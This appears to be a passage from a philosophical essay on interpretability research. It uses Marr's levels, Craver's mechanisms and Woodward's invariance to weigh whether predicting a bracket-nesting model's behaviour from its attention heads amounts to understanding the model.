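The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can understand a system that processes information. For a bracket model that follows NESTED, they might look like this:

| Level | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does the system compute, and why? | Whether the brackets are correctly nested |
| Algorithmic | What steps and representations does it use? | It tracks the depth and flags any value below zero |
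| Implementational | What carries out those steps? | Particular attention heads and feed-forward networks |

(For Marr, the implementational level is the physical one. For a neural network that would strictly mean the computer chips, but researchers usually apply the term to the network's parts.)

Ablating a head tests a claim about implementation. Li and colleagues say they are interested in the levels above implementation, so an ablation with no effect doesn't refute them. Knowing what a system computes is a form of understanding, and it doesn't require knowing anything about the parts. Someone who knows that a calculator adds can predict its answer to a sum it has never processed.

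But Li and colleagues don't settle on one of the higher levels. They describe their objective first as both computational and algorithmic, then as computational, and in their conclusions as algorithmic. This matters because correctly predicting a model's answers gives much better evidence about what the model computes than about the steps it uses.

### Does the forecast reveal the algorithm?

Two different algorithms can give the same answer on every input. One way to check nesting is to track the depth, as in the definition of NESTED. Another is to delete every adjacent pair "()" repeatedly and accept the string only if nothing is left. For the string "())(", the first method finds a depth of −1 at the third bracket. The second deletes the first two brackets and then stops, because the remaining ")(" contains no "()" to delete. Both reject the string, and they agree on all other strings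 too. If researchers correctly forecast that a model will follow NESTED, their success doesn't show which of these methods it uses, if either.

The OOD strings can't even distinguish a model that checks nesting from one that rejects anything unusual. Craver describes an experiment by Daniel Povinelli that distinguishes two similar possibilities. Chimpanzees had to use a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a small trap in its floor. Only three of seven learned to insert the stick at the end farther from the peanut, which kept the peanut away from the trap. They might have understood the trap or learned only to use the far end. Povinelli then turned the tube over, which made the trap harmless, and the three still used the far end.

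Craver takes this as evidence that understanding a mechanism is more useful than knowing a regularity. The upside-down tube test doesn't quite show that, because the chimpanzees' rule still worked there. But it does show that a well-chosen test of behaviour can reveal something about the reasoning behind it.

This suggests that the instrumentalist's best reply is to predict more than the overall rule. Algorithms that agree in principle tend to make different mistakes when they run on limited hardware. In the uniform-attention method described earlier, a depth of −1 at the third token gave an average of −1/3. In a string with 19 pairs "()" followed by ")(", the only violation is at the 39th token, where the average is −1/39. A network with imprecise arithmetic would be more likely to miss this violation than the earlier one. A network that deletes pairs in rounds would have no special difficulty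 with this string, because one round removes all 19 pairs, but it would struggle with deep nesting, which takes many rounds.

Correctly predicting which strings a model gets wrong would be evidence about its algorithm. Li and colleagues predicted only whether a model's answers fall mostly on one side or belong to a particular group, so their result doesn't provide that evidence.

An instrumentalist can also point out that the forecast draws on both the model's behaviour and its internals. If a head reliably separates violations from other tokens, the network must have information about where the violations are, which just comparing the number of opening and closing brackets doesn't require. This makes some algorithms more plausible than others, although a network may also hold information that it hardly uses.

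### If uninterpreted statistics predict as well

The hierarchical head predicted the models' behaviour about as well as a random forest that used attention statistics chosen without reference to nesting. For each model, the forest received five measurements, including the largest attention weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string, each summarised by its average, lowest and highest value across the heads.

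This result is awkward for a strict instrumentalist, who holds that only correct predictions matter. On that view, the forest is as good as the interpretation, and there seems to be no reason to interpret the head. An instrumentalist who thinks the interpretation has some further value has to accept that prediction was not the only goal.

The best reply is that two predictors with the same AUROC can differ in what else they let someone predict. A researcher can use the short description "this head separates violations from other tokens" to make predictions about strings of a new length or a task with two types of bracket. The researcher can't use the 15 statistics to make those predictions without collecting new data and refitting the forest. In Dennett's terms, the interpretation would then be the more efficient description, because it covers more cases with fewer words.

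The main strength of this reply is that it lets researchers measure the value of interpretation. But the tests so far give it little support. When Li and colleagues held out a whole combination of training settings, the head's score fell about as much as the forest's. They also used a different attention pattern for the question task, defined specifically for that task, so it isn't clear that the bracket interpretation transfers to anything new.

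Craver's defence of mechanisms is also practical. He argues that explanatory models are more useful than merely predictive ones for control and manipulation, because they show when a familiar regularity might break down. This narrows the disagreement, since an instrumentalist and a mechanist can both judge an explanation by its uses and differ over whether those uses include changing the system.

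The difference between predicting a model's behaviour and understanding it matters when a developer acts on the pattern. A developer can use an attention head to choose among trained models without affecting the link between the head and the rule. Training models to develop the head may break that link, just as forcing a barometer's needle upwards would make the barometer useless. For instance, rewarding grammatical attention in BERT did not improve its grammar.

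### What an intervention leaves unexplained

Causal evidence can also fail to explain how a model works. An ablation can show that a component matters without showing what it computes, just as a randomised trial can show that a drug helps patients recover without showing how it works.

When Li and colleagues flattened attention in models with violation-detecting heads, out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy fell. Even if disrupting those heads caused the drop, their output might encode whether the string contains any violation, how many it contains, or how far the depth falls below zero. Removing the heads would lower accuracy in each case. To help distinguish these possibilities, researchers could, for example, copy a head's output from a string with ten violations into a run on a string with one. If the output encodes only whether there is a violation, the copy should change little. If it encodes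 the number, later layers should respond as if there were more.

Until someone does such tests, verbs like "encode", "process" and "represent" can hide how little we know about a component. Craver calls these filler terms because they indicate that a part has some role, but not what it does to fill it. They are harmless as placeholders for future work, but they create an illusion of understanding when people forget that they are placeholders. In "The head supports the NESTED rule", "supports" is a filler term, even though the statement is based on an experiment.

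A causal finding can also fail to hold on new data. The effects of ablation on familiar strings did little to predict its effects on out-of-distribution strings, and Li and colleagues cite other research in which features controlled a model's behaviour on one kind of data but not another. They therefore argue that causal tests don't deserve their status as the gold standard for understanding a model.

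Woodward (1997) offers a partial answer to this. He distinguishes invariant relationships, which stay the same under certain changes, from laws of nature. A spring pulls back in proportion to how far someone stretches it, but only up to a point. The relationship is still causal within that range. Likewise, an ablation result on familiar strings can be correct for those strings and fail elsewhere. How good an explanation is depends partly on how wide this range is.

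The answer defends the causal claim but doesn't show that the claim is useful to someone who has to deploy the model. An ablation on familiar inputs doesn't reveal which unfamiliar inputs will make the result fail. To find out where the result holds, researchers have to make predictions about new conditions and check them, as Li and colleagues recommend. Those predictions can be about interventions as well as ordinary behaviour.

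The line-break study did some of both, by changing the model's character count and making the prediction about "@@". In a similar test for brackets, researchers would use one model's attention on familiar strings to predict which OOD strings it will misjudge. They would then change what the head attends to and predict which of those errors should disappear. An uninterpreted statistic might match the first prediction, but it would not help researchers make the second. A single ablation that only lowered the model's accuracy could not have produced either prediction.
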